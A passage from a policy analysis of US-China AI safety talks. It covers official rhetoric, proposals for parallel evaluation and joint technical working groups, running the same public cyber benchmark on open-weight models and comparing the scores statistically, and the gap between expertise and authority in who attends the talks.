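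How officials talk about the findings may do more damage than the findings themselves. Bessent described the incident channel on 10 November and ten days later spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. AsiaOne's report gives no examples. If Bessent knew of real attacks, they were closer to the incidents the channel is meant for than anything CAISI has published, and China would need details to act on them. Xiao asks both governments to tone down such language and avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Neither request would require CAISI to stop testing.

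China also has work to do. Xiao writes that Beijing has repeatedly asked for technical engagement instead of politicised discussion, but has not publicly stated its own aims for the dialogue. Beijing could easily have started with a technical reply to one of CAISI's reports.

### Testing the same models in parallel

Many people who disagree about the purpose of the talks accept some exchange about testing. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models before release. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe an approach in which each country would adopt a safety measure because it found the measure useful, without requiring a concession from the other. This avoids the problem of verifying promises, since neither side would make any.

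Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would limit AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, in the United States. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. Comparing test methods should be acceptable to R Street because it limits nobody. It would be too little for McGuire, but to limit what models can do, both countries would need to agree on how to measure it.

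Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and bring the two countries' evaluation methods closer. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* also suggests a working group, which would begin with low-cost information sharing and move on to technical cooperation. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has said that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder this.

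The simplest first project would be for an institute in each country to run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight models. Both could download GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so neither would need the other's permission or secrets. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have both already used one such benchmark, Cybench.

The institutes would then compare scores, which can differ by chance alone. If a model solves half of all tasks and each institute tries *n* of them, their scores will differ by more than about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*) only one time in 20. That is 22 percentage points for the 40 tasks in Cybench and 7 for 400 tasks. A larger gap would suggest that the institutes had used different settings, tools or time limits, and they could look for the cause together. Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was 3.8% on 41 tasks, while CAISI's was about 61%. Even allowing for their different scoring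 rules, two institutes comparing these scores would have noticed that something was wrong.

Such a project would not settle who leads in AI, and it would leave out the most capable American models. MacCarthy and Schonander think giving Chinese institutions access to those is politically impossible for now. China might object that its best models would be examined closely while America's stayed hidden. CAISI could partly remedy this by running the agreed tests on closed American models itself and publishing the records. Chinese evaluators would still have to trust CAISI not to leave anything out, but they could first check its work on the open-weight models.

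The talks also depend on who attends. In Geneva, technical experts faced diplomats, and in September 2026 AI came up in talks between economic officials. Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about these models, while governments have the authority to act. Xiao calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap". She adds that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and suggests online meetings or third countries as safer venues. Researchers also need assurance that they won't lose a visa or cause political trouble for their employers by taking part. Without it, the engineers who could explain why two scores differ are unlikely to attend.
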